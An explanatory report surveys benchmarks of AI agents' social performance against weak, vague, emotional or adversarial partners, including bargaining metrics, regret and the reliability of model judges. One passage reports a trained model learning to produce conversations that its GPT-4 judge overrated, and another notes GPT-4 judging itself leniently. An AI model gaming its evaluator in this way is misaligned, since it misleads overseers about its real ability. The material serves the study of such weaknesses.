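# How well AI agents and people keep up their social performance against partners who try to lower it

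## What it means for a partner to work against your score

Researchers test an AI system's social ability by giving it a goal to achieve in a conversation. The system is usually a language agent, a program that uses a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to converse and act towards a goal. It may have to sell a car above a certain price, or spend an evening with a friend without revealing a secret. The system's partner is another language agent, a person or a simple script. When the conversation ends, a scoring rule converts the result into numbers. People can take the same tests.

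A sale can be scored with arithmetic. For less precise goals, many researchers use a model judge, a language model that reads the conversation and scores the participants. In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026), for instance, the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 10 for how far an agent reached its goals, and another from −5 to 5 for how the conversation affected its relationships. Social performance then means how well a party reaches its goals while preserving relationships, keeping secrets and following social rules, as scored by the particular test.

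In this report, the tested party is the one whose score counts, and the counterpart is the other party. The counterpart is part of the task because the tested party's best move depends on what the counterpart does. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a role-play test with private goals, gives the example of a seller who wants at least $3,400 for a used BMW. The seller should ask for more if the buyer's first offer is high, but argue for the car's value or threaten to walk away if it is very low.

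The same agent can therefore score differently with different partners. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent running on a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher when its partner ran on a larger model. The scores of a 3-billion-parameter agent did not rise steadily with partner size, and one version of that agent was more likely to reach its goal with a 3-billion-parameter partner than with one of 14 or 32 billion.

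Two 2026 papers use different partner setups, but neither includes a partner that tries to lower the tested model's score. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes a benchmark with one fixed, unscored partner, so a difference between two tested models cannot come from a change in the partner. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which five models each played buyer and seller against all five, over 15,000 negotiations. A fixed partner allows a fair ranking, but that ranking may hold only for that partner. A tournament averages results across partners, which can hide a model's very poor results against one of them.

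### One price to haggle over

Bargaining over a single price is the simplest setting for seeing what changes when a partner works against your score. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 and a seller will accept 60 or more. These limits are their reservation prices, and neither knows the other's. Both could accept any price from 60 to 100, a range called the zone of possible agreement, so they have 40 units of value to divide.

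Bergemann and colleagues define the buyer's share of the value as (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) and the seller's as (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*), where *b* is the buyer's reservation price, *s* is the seller's and *p* is the price they agree on. The two shares add up to one. If *b* is 100 and *s* is 60, a deal at 80 gives the buyer 20/40, or one half, and a deal at 95 gives the buyer 5/40, or one eighth. If they don't reach a deal, both get zero.

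A buyer who agrees to 104 scores −4/40, which is worse than walking away. Since the buyer can always walk away, a score below zero requires a mistake by the buyer as well as pressure from the seller.

### Four kinds of counterpart

Suppose the buyer ends with a poor score. Four quite different sellers could be on the other side.

A seller is an adversarial counterpart when it gains from the buyer's loss and aims to lower the buyer's score or steer the buyer to a choice against the buyer's own interest. Weak, unclear and rival sellers are ordinary counterparts, however badly a conversation with them goes. A weak seller loses track of the offers or breaks off by accident, and both sides miss a deal worth having. An unclear seller may bargain competently, but its messages leave the buyer guessing what it wants. A rival seller wants a high price for itself, and the buyer's loss is a by-product.

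Rivals and adversaries are easy to confuse, because while the two sides haggle inside the zone, every unit the seller gains is a unit the buyer loses. They behave differently when the seller must give up something to hurt the buyer. If the buyer makes a final offer of 65, a rival seller accepts, since 5 units are better than none. A pure adversary refuses, giving up its own 5 units so that the buyer loses 35.

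By this standard, some counterparts labelled "adversarial" are just tough rivals. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in price negotiations with a scripted counterpart whose hidden limits and rules the evaluators knew exactly. Of the script's six versions, the one labelled adversarial bargains hard, writes tense, high-pressure messages, and has an aggressive underlying stance in 80% of negotiations. But it never gives up a deal merely to hurt the other side.

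Two of the other varieties send flat messages that reveal nothing about the script's stance, which makes them a mild form of the unclear counterpart. All 13 models took a larger share from scripts with flat messages than from scripts with informative ones, so a counterpart that is hard to read does not lower scores in every setting. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to models over-reacting to friendly wording and making needless concessions.

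### Five measures

Write *v*(T, C) for the average score that tested party T reaches over many conversations with counterpart C. Five quantities follow.

- **Ordinary score**, *M*(T): the average of *v*(T, O) over a set of ordinary counterparts O.
- **Lowest score**, *L*(T): the smallest *v*(T, C) over every counterpart C in a permitted set.
- **Score drop**, *D*(T, C) = *M*(T) − *v*(T, C): what the tested party loses when adversary C replaces the ordinary counterparts.
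- **Best attainable score**, *B*(C): the highest *v*(T′, C) that any tested party T′ could reach against C.
- **Regret**, *R*(T, C) = *B*(C) − *v*(T, C): what the tested party left on the table against C.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces two rules for choosing under ignorance to twentieth-century statisticians. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the best worst-case score, and Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

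The two rules can disagree because the score drop and regret measure different things. Against an ordinary seller, who holds at 80, the buyer with a limit of 100 pays 80 and scores one half. Against a second seller, who never goes below 95 whatever the buyer does, the same buyer pays 95 and scores one eighth. The drop of three eighths is large, but the regret is zero because one eighth is the best attainable score against this seller.

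A third seller bluffs that 95 is final but would have gone down to 70 for a buyer who held out. Our buyer believes the bluff and pays 95. The price and the drop are the same as before, but the best attainable score is now 30/40, or three quarters, and the regret is five eighths.

With a single ordinary counterpart O, a line of algebra shows how the two measures fit together:

*v*(T, O) − *v*(T, C) = [*B*(O) − *B*(C)] + [*R*(T, C) − *R*(T, O)]

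The first bracket is the change in the most anyone could have got, and the second is the change in how far the tested party fell short of that. With the immovable seller, the first bracket accounts for the whole drop. With the bluffing seller, the first bracket is negative (one half minus three quarters), but the second is positive and larger.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much a ranking by score drop can differ from a ranking by regret. Except for the last column, the table covers only negotiations in which a deal was possible and the script was under no unusual time pressure, and scores are shares of the available value. The last column covers the whole test, including negotiations where no deal was possible, and gives the average distance from a reference player in price units on a 100-unit scale.

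| Tested party | Average over the five other scripts | Hard-bargaining script | Score drop | Distance from reference, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 11.6 |
| Fixed rule (concedes 30% of the remaining distance per offer) | 0.38 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 8.5 |

Each score against the hard bargainer is uncertain by about 0.05 either way, so the small differences in drop between GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 are not meaningful. The contrast with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, is real. Its score dropped the least of the three under pressure because it was already very low, and it was by far the furthest from the reference. Over the whole test, it closed only 52% of the possible deals.

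The reference player is a somewhat unfair standard because it has full information about the script, including the hidden reservation price. No real negotiator has this information, so the distance from the reference player overstates true regret.

### Limits on the adversary

A seller who refuses every offer reduces any buyer's score to zero, however skilled the buyer is. The drop then equals the buyer's ordinary score, so measuring it adds no information about the buyer. If the permitted set includes such a seller, *L*(T) is at most zero for everyone.

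Dennis and colleagues met the same problem outside conversation when they had one program design mazes for another to learn in. A designer rewarded only for the learner's failure can easily succeed by walling off the goal. So they sent a second learner into the same maze and rewarded the designer for the difference between the second learner's score and the first's. In a sealed maze both learners fail, so the difference is zero and the designer gets no reward. It has to look for mazes that are hard for the first learner but still possible for the second. The difference estimates the first learner's regret, using the second learner's score in place of the best attainable score.

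Minimising worst-case regret also has a proven advantage over maximin. If outcomes divide into clear successes and clear failures, and some strategy succeeds wherever success is possible, then minimising worst-case regret selects such a strategy. Maximin doesn't guarantee this, because if one maze in the set is impossible, every strategy has the same worst case.

Another way is to write the limits into the counterpart's rules. Zhang and colleagues' scripted counterparts can break off only from the halfway point, and only when the current offer is worse than their reservation price. Their price offers can never move backwards. An experimenter can also give an adversary a fixed budget of rewards, so that it must choose when to hand them out.

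All of this assumes that someone can tell whether a partner is hard or impossible to do well against, and often nobody can. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a rule of thumb for training tasks, which is to treat a task that no run has ever solved as unsolvable and give it a regret of zero. The rule is practical, but in social tests it can hide a mistake that everyone makes. If every buyer so far has fallen for the same bluff, the best score on record is the bluffed one, so they all get a regret of zero.

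### The worst case found and the true worst case

*L*(T) is the minimum score over every counterpart in the permitted set. Researchers can try only some of these counterparts, so the lowest score they find is an upper bound on the worst case, and the true minimum may well be lower.

Game researchers have studied this problem for years as exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could win from a given player. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), computing that opponent is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and intractable for the much larger no-limit game. The problem is harder still in open conversation, which has no list of legal moves.

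The usual substitute is to train an opponent and see how well it does. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from more advanced versions. Solly had probably improved, but its remaining weaknesses may also have been harder for these opponents to find, so the paper treats its figures as a lower bound on what an optimal opponent could win.

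Training several opponents tightens the bound but doesn't make it exact. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes training three, each by a different method, and keeping the result of the strongest. *Approximate exploitability* also measures how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. This is useful because two players may both survive a test even though one would start losing after twice as much opponent training and the other only after a thousand times as much.

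Failure in such a test is therefore stronger evidence about the buyer's worst case than success. If one permitted seller reliably holds the buyer to one eighth, the buyer's worst case is one eighth or lower, whatever later tests show. If the buyer gets one half, a better adversary may still push the buyer's score lower.

### Selective robustness

A tested party can also protect its score by ignoring its counterpart. The fixed rule in the table makes its offers by formula, regardless of what the other side writes, and the hard bargainer gets no more out of it than the other scripts do. Even under pressure, though, Claude Opus 4.7 takes 0.58 of the value, compared with the rule's 0.40.

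The fixed rule lacks what Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) call selective robustness in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*. A selectively robust model behaves the same under changes that should not matter and responds in the right direction to changes that should. Both requirements are necessary, because a model that always makes the same choice meets the first perfectly, and a model that responds strongly to its situation may be responding to the wording.

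In their experiment, which had no adversary, a language model played a hospital's supply manager and chose whether to transfer emergency supplies to a second hospital or keep them. In one version, a shared regional arrangement covered both hospitals, and in the other, each had its own local arrangement. The payoffs were identical, but the researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They wrote each version in four ways meant to carry the same meaning, such as prose and bullet points.

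Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded strongly to the arrangement once the prompt tied it to the decision. Sol also became more consistent across the four wordings, but Terra did not. Under one local version, Terra transferred the supplies with a probability of 89.9% after one wording and at most 0.9% after the other three. The study covers a single scenario, and no independent readers checked that the wordings were equivalent, but a slight difference in meaning is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

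In the bargaining example, a selectively robust buyer ignores the seller repeating "final offer" in a louder tone but raises their offer when the seller produces an invoice showing that the goods cost 90. A buyer who has resolved never to pay more than 80 also resists the louder tone, but fails to respond to the invoice. That resolve helps against the bluffing seller, who would have come down to 70, but it leaves the buyer with nothing against the seller who truly never goes below 95, when one eighth was available.

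## Role-play conversations in which a weak partner lowers both scores

A partner can lower the tested party's score without trying to. Evidence for this goes back to SOTOPIA, the 2023 role-play test with the used BMW. Its models are now very old, but many newer results build on its tasks and scoring rules.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, to draft 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and corrected the drafts by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality and a secret. Each scenario is used with five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. Both players know the setting, but each knows only their own goal. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100, and the buyer wants to pay $80 while the seller wants to get $90. Friends and relatives can also read each other's profiles, except for the secrets, while strangers know nothing about each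 other.

The players take turns. On each turn, a player can speak, make a gesture, do something physical such as playing music, stay silent or leave. The conversation ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. The limit is 20 because people could finish most tasks in that many turns. A judge then scores each player on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
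| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved their private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or worsened |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Money, goods or longer-term gains such as a job |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the player revealed what they wanted to hide |
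| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of manners, morals or law |

Many papers also report the average of the seven scores. Leaking a critical secret lowers that average as much as completely failing at a goal that the player could have fully achieved.

### What a weak partner costs

Zhou and colleagues paired four models in every combination. Averaged over all partners, GPT-4 scored 7.62 for goal completion, GPT-3.5 scored 6.45, Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat scored 5.38 and MPT-30b-chat, a smaller open model, scored 4.10. A model's overall score tended to fall when its partner was weak, although nobody had told the partner to obstruct it.

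In one task, two characters had to find a mutual friend. GPT-4 asked whether its partner, Llama-2, knew its friends, but Llama-2 didn't answer. GPT-4 pointed this out and tried to return to the question, but Llama-2 kept ignoring it and both failed. GPT-4 could do little because it needed information that only its partner had.

Zhou and colleagues describe most of their scenarios as fundamentally cooperative, which helps explain why a weak partner lowers both scores on average. In a pure contest over price, a seller would benefit from a buyer who bargains badly.

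In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran similar pairings with newer models on SOTOPIA-style tasks. The table gives goal achievement in per cent, as scored by a model judge. The three partners are open Qwen models from Alibaba with 7, 8 and 35 billion parameters.

| Tested party | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training in social dialogue | 50.2 | 54.3 | 63.6 |
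| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 47.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.0 | 30.3 | 32.1 |

Every tested party did better with each larger partner. GPT-5.5 scored 78.9 with a copy of itself as partner and 21.9 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. That drop is larger than the 12.7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B when both play with Qwen2.5-7B. In these tasks, a weak partner can matter more than a large difference in the tested party's own ability.

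GPT-5.5 also had the highest score with every partner, so its regret, measured against the best recorded score, is zero with all of them. The whole drop in its score reflects a lower best score with the weaker partner. A more skilful player might still score higher with Qwen2.5-7B, in which case GPT-5.5's true regret is above zero.

Relationship scores rose less consistently with the partner's strength. GPT-5.5's score rose with each stronger partner, but Gemma-3-4B's was lower with Qwen3.5-35B than with either of the smaller Qwen models.

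In groups, a weak partner can also be hard to identify. If one player ruins a joint project, everyone scores badly and that player looks no worse than the rest. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, call such a player a "spoiler" and correct for it with "parallel games". Besides comparing two models that played together, they compare the models' scores from separate runs of the same game against identical opponents. A spoiler then looks worse than a model that helped those opponents succeed.

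The researchers ran 928 games among eight models, each with two to five players. The games mixed cooperation and competition, and players exchanged private messages before each move. GPT-5 ranked highest and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model ranked lowest, but the Mistral model outperformed GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. When the researchers removed the messages, the differences between models shrank considerably.

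A model judge also rated how much each conversation changed a player's reasoning and decisions. Players who were easier to influence tended to finish with worse results. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that being easy to sway worsens a player's results even when, as here, opponents are pursuing their own goals rather than trying to cause harm.

When one model plays every role, its weaknesses as a partner also lower its score. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, using groups of three to five players who must share some facts and protect others. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the human resources officer must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave. The players' goals contain hints about other players' secrets, to encourage them to probe. The score runs from 0 to 1 and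 is a geometric mean of results for sharing the right facts, asking the right person, working quickly and avoiding serious leaks, so a very low result on any one of these pulls the whole score towards zero. The best model, GPT-5, scored 0.62, and all six struggled to seek out the information they needed.

### People on the 20 hardest tasks

Zhou and colleagues also put people into the role-plays. They had the resources for only a small part of the 450 tasks, so they looked for those on which GPT-4 might score furthest below the best any model might reach. For each task, they estimated that best score (the average plus three standard deviations) and the worst GPT-4 might get (its average minus three standard deviations). They kept the 20 tasks with the widest gap between the two estimates.

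This gap is a crude version of regret, and the researchers cite Dennis and colleagues' work with mazes as a model for it. The selection also favours people, because it picks out tasks that GPT-4 found hard without a similar search for tasks that people find hard. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the two compare on ordinary tasks.

People held 20 conversations with each other and 40 with GPT-4, without knowing which kind of partner they had. Both GPT-4 and human raters then scored the conversations. These are the scores for goal completion:

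| Tested party | Counterpart | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
| Person | GPT-4 | 5.95 | 6.53 |
| Person | Person | 6.15 | 6.05 |

The fairest comparison is between GPT-4 and people when both had a human partner. People scored 1.30 points higher when GPT-4 was the judge, which is statistically significant, and 0.80 points higher with human raters, which is not significant with so few conversations. People probably did better on these tasks, but it is uncertain by how much.

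There is no clear sign that GPT-4 lowered its partners' scores. People who talked to GPT-4 scored 0.20 lower than people who talked to each other according to the model judge, but 0.48 higher according to the human raters.

People and GPT-4 bargained differently. In one task, a seller offered a phone for $650 and the buyer's target was $454. GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so further haggling could only push the price above its target. A person in the same role opened at $400, arguing that the phone had no warranty and might not really be new. People who bargained this way often paid less than GPT-4's target.

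People also held on to their goals for longer than GPT-4 did. When two characters had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to keep arguing for their own choice. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it restated what the other player had said before answering. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 overly helpful.

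A hostile counterpart could exploit both of GPT-4's habits by treating its opening offer as a starting point and then waiting for it to compromise. The study did not include such a counterpart, and later models may not share these habits.

### How far to trust the model judge

To check GPT-4 as a judge, Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with those of human raters on about 200 conversations. For goal completion, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.71 when a model played the character and 0.78 when a person did, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

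On most other dimensions, the judge's scores correlated less with the human raters' scores when the player was a person. The correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.34 for financial benefits, from 0.56 to 0.49 for relationships, from 0.45 to 0.27 for believability and from 0.33 to 0.19 for knowledge. It rose from 0.33 to 0.42 for social rules. The figures for people are less certain because only 42 of the conversations involved a person.

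Comparisons between people and AI are therefore fairly safe on goal completion, but on other dimensions an apparent difference may come from the judge. On the 20 hard tasks, for example, GPT-4 as judge gave GPT-4 a 0 for social rules, the best possible score, and gave the people it talked to −0.60. Human raters gave them −0.38 and −0.70, a gap about half as large.

GPT-4 was also too lenient when scoring secrets and social rules, often giving higher scores than any of the human raters. This is a serious weakness for tests of resilience, because an adversary may well try to coax out a secret or provoke the tested party into breaking a rule, and a lenient judge would miss some of these failures.

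Training a model on conversations that a judge rated highly can make the judge even less reliable. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *SOTOPIA-π*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4's ratings of goal completion. On the hard tasks, GPT-4 then scored the trained model almost as high as a GPT-4 agent (5.71 against 5.89), while human raters found a larger gap (4.29 against 5.25). The trained model had improved, but it had also learned to produce conversations that GPT-4 overrated.

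Researchers now use newer judges, such as GPT-5, which scores the same seven dimensions in *One Model, All Roles* (2026). *SocialGym* (2026) tests SOTOPIA's scoring rules on games with definite results. Across 15,501 pairs of players who had earned different rewards in the same competitive game, the judge's overall score agreed with the rewards 92.5% of the time, with ties counting as half. Without the goal dimension, agreement was 81.0%.

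These figures are encouraging but overly favorable, because the judge could read the results in the transcript. Judging whether one friend has really persuaded another is harder. The social-rules score also could not separate honest players from deceptive ones. It was almost always 0 because deception within a game did not count as a violation.

Judges' scores are also noisy. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) made eight versions of each of 50 conversations, changing only a space, some punctuation or a single word. The variance of the goal scores within a set of eight reached 0.6, or a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. This noise largely averages out over hundreds of conversations, but it makes a single conversation poor evidence that an adversary did any harm.

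### Why a partner's rudeness counts against the tested party

The relationship score depends on both players, because Zhou and colleagues instruct the judge to work out how the relationship between them changed. If an adversary insults a tested party who stays polite, the relationship gets worse and the tested party's score falls, however accurate the judge is. Against a sufficiently rude adversary, the best attainable relationship score is low for everyone, so the score drop can be large even when the regret is zero.

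The scoring can also reward giving in. A tested party may keep the relationship intact by giving a bully whatever they want, and may damage it by refusing. Scoring on social rules can have a similar effect. In their guidelines for human raters, Zhou and colleagues approve a small deduction for a character who kept negotiating after the other had offered him pizza and dessert. The rater thought he should have given in out of respect. That may be fair between friends, but if the generous offer is a manipulator's tactic, the deduction penalises the tested party for resisting.

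One remedy is to score only the tested party's own conduct. Another is to run several tested parties against the same adversary and compare their relationship scores, as Shoresh and colleagues do with parallel games. The damage the adversary does to all their scores then largely cancels out.

### Newer comparisons with people

Later models score well above the 6.15 that people scored in 2023 on SOTOPIA's hard subset, but this doesn't show that they have overtaken people, because the test has changed. In Wang, Chong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 6.97 and a specially trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 7.65. Those experiments used a hard subset of 70 tasks instead of 20, GPT-4o instead of a person as the partner, and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 as the judge. The *SocialRL* pairings show how much changing only the partner can affect scores.

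Two more recent studies include people directly. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) collected 2,221 real conversations from a social networking app and used 312 of them for a detailed study of eight models. The best models reasoned about the social situation better than a human expert but wrote worse replies than people did. Because the conversations had already taken place, the other speaker could not react to a model's reply, so the study leaves out most of what a difficult partner does.

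The other study, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), had 11 models and 50 people play 24 games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Level 1 has single encounters between two players, level 2 repeats them, level 3 brings in groups, and level 4 adds private information, hidden roles and deception. Each player gets three scores out of 100, one for actions and results, one for stated reasoning and one for communication.

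| Tested party | Actions, level 1 | Actions, level 4 | Reasoning, level 4 | Communication, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.3 | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 92.7 | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 91.3 | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Ten of the 11 models scored higher than people on actions at level 1, but only five did at level 4. People's scores fell by 5.6 points between the two levels, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's fell by 13.1. So many models' scores fell more than people's in games that involve deception, although the strongest models still scored higher than people. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

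Level 4 scores also differed widely between games, which the average doesn't show. In Werewolf, where some players conceal their roles and the others try to expose them, people scored 87 for their actions and beat every model. In Kuhn poker, a very small bluffing game that rewards calculation, people scored 72 and GPT-5.1 scored 90.

Xie and colleagues also report that people were more consistent than models across action, reasoning and communication. The average scores support this for models built for long reasoning, such as GPT-5 pro, which reasoned very well at level 4 but communicated poorly. They don't support it for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose three scores are closer together than people's, though averages can hide inconsistency within individual games. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged everyone's reasoning, including its own. The action scores are more reliable because they are calculated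 by fixed rules.

However, the games change along with the difficulty, so the fall from level 1 to level 4 is not a score drop in the sense of the previous section. The models' opponents included a script that always refuses to cooperate. Measuring how much such an opponent lowers scores would require comparing results against it with results against a cooperative player in the same game, but the level scores average over all opponents.

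## Partners made vague, culturally mismatched or emotional

A weak model used as a partner ignores questions, loses track of the topic and bargains badly. To measure the effect of unclear communication alone, researchers have to keep the partner's goals fixed and change only how it talks. *Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with scenarios from SOTOPIA. It instructs the partner to communicate badly in one particular way and gives the tested party the normal instructions.

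### Three barriers

Xuan and colleagues drew three "communication barriers" from research in psychology and the social sciences. With semantic vagueness, the counterpart replaces names and details with pronouns and filler, as in "It might work you know what I mean." With sociocultural mismatch, it speaks indirectly and the listener misunderstands. For example, it may say "We'll think about it" as a refusal, and the listener takes it as a postponement. With emotional interference, it expresses feelings in place of content, as in "I'm too upset to explain—just figure it out yourself!"

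The prompt that creates each barrier has two layers. The first is a general directive, such as to overuse pronouns and ellipses. The second adds more specific settings to make the behaviour repeatable. These settings cover the overall style, verbal devices such as placeholder nouns or indirect refusals, ways to block understanding such as withholding confirmation, and example patterns.

The counterpart is unclear rather than adversarial. It keeps its own private goal, and the standard prompt still tells it to try its best to achieve that goal. Withholding confirmation does obstruct the tested party, but the counterpart gains nothing from lowering that party's score and isn't told to try.

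SOTOPIA's public scenario descriptions can reveal the players' goals, which would let a tested party get around the barrier. Xuan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each description as one short sentence without roles, target prices or amounts. In the antique-chair scenario, the $100 asking price would have to be removed. This makes the test cleaner but also makes the tested party depend more on what the counterpart chooses to reveal.

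GPT-4o also judged the conversations. Besides some of SOTOPIA's dimensions, Xuan and colleagues report two new scores from 1 to 5. Despite its name, a higher "unresolved confusion" score means less confusion, from 1 for an incoherent conversation to 5 for one with no confusion. "Mutual understanding" is 5 when both players clearly understand each other's goals, intentions and strategies.

Both of these scores measure the pair, so a tested party who works out exactly what a vague partner wants can still score low if the partner never understands them. Full understanding also isn't always in the tested party's interest, since a buyer who hides their top price is bargaining well.

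### What the barriers cost

Xuan and colleagues ran 180 episodes for each barrier and 180 without one, with GPT-4o-mini as the barrier counterpart. They call the four tested models "frontier" models, but all four are small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. These are their scores for goal completion, out of 10:

| Tested party | No barrier | Vagueness | Sociocultural mismatch | Emotional interference |
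|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.60 | 5.61 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.48 | 5.99 | 5.71 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.73 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 6.48 |
| Mistral-8B | 6.83 | 3.91 | 5.31 | 4.48 |

Every barrier lowered every model's score, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost the least on average, so size doesn't explain which models lost less. No single barrier lowered goal scores the most for every model. Vagueness was the most harmful barrier for Mistral-8B and the least harmful for the other three models.

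The barriers differ more clearly on other dimensions. The next table averages the four models' scores.

| Score (range) | No barrier | Vagueness | Sociocultural mismatch | Emotional interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unresolved confusion (1 to 5, 5 = none) | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mutual understanding (1 to 5) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Vagueness hurt mutual understanding most. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 4.56 to 1.76, and Mistral-8B scored 1.00, the lowest possible, on SOTOPIA's hard tasks. Emotional interference hurt relationships most, partly because the relationship score also reflects the partner's behaviour.

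Xuan and colleagues also conclude that sociocultural mismatch causes the most lasting confusion, but they seem to have read their scale backwards here. A higher score means less confusion, and all four models scored highest under sociocultural mismatch.

They also conclude that relationships are more fragile than goals, because relationship scores fell by 45% on average and goal scores by 20–30%. But a percentage fall means little on a scale with zero in the middle. Both scales span ten points, and goal scores fell by more points (about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for relationships). Mutual understanding also fell a lot, by about 2.1 points on a scale that spans only four.

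### How much of the drop was avoidable

Qwen3-4B had the highest goal score in every condition, so its scores can stand in for the best attainable ones. Under vagueness, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 1.99, of which 0.92 came from a drop in the best recorded score (from 7.73 to 6.81) and 1.07 from a rise in GPT-4o-mini's regret (from 0.13 to 1.20). The split is also roughly even for the other two barriers.

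GPT-4o-mini could therefore have scored at least a point higher with each kind of difficult partner, assuming the judge was fair to both models. It is unknown whether a better player could have avoided the rest of the drop in score. Some goals may have been impossible for any player, such as finding a mutual friend when the partner calls everybody "that person".

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025), a study of booking assistants, avoids this problem. Its simulated users were impatient, wandered off topic, asked for unavailable services or sent incomplete messages such as "Book train, 2". A program tracked which details the user had given and made sure the user supplied the rest. A model then checked each finished conversation, and the researchers reran any in which the user had left out something essential.

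Under these conditions, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini dropped only slightly. In one set of booking tasks, it succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with cooperative users and 88.2% with users who sent incomplete messages. Weaker models dropped more, with Llama-3.1-70B falling from 62.6% to 48.6% and GPT-4.1-nano from 23.6% to 14.7%.

Booking a train is a simpler social task than most of SOTOPIA's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a competent model can handle garbled messages as long as it eventually gets the information, and that missing information causes part of the drop in performance in SocialVeil.

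### Two remedies

Xuan and colleagues tried to make the two Qwen models more resilient in two ways. The simpler was to instruct the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what the partner had said. The other was to train them. Each model first learned to imitate successful conversations in which GPT-4o had faced a partner with the barriers, then practised against the same partner and learned from its own best attempts.

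| Tested party and barrier | Goal, no remedy | Goal, instruction | Goal, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, vagueness | 5.99 | 6.07 | 6.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sociocultural | 5.71 | 5.87 | 5.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, emotional | 5.47 | 5.74 | 5.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, vagueness | 6.81 | 7.08 | 7.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, sociocultural | 6.45 | 6.85 | 6.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 6.48 | 6.55 | 6.52 |

Training raised goal scores by about 0.2 points on average, no more than a sentence or two of advice did. Many of the gains from both remedies are within the margins of 0.2 to 0.3 that Xuan and colleagues give for the scores without a remedy.

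Training improved the two new measures more, by about 8% on average. Under vagueness, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B's mutual understanding rose from 1.91 to 2.15, compared with 4.45 without a barrier. Even these gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the training conversations with the same scoring method they used for the test.

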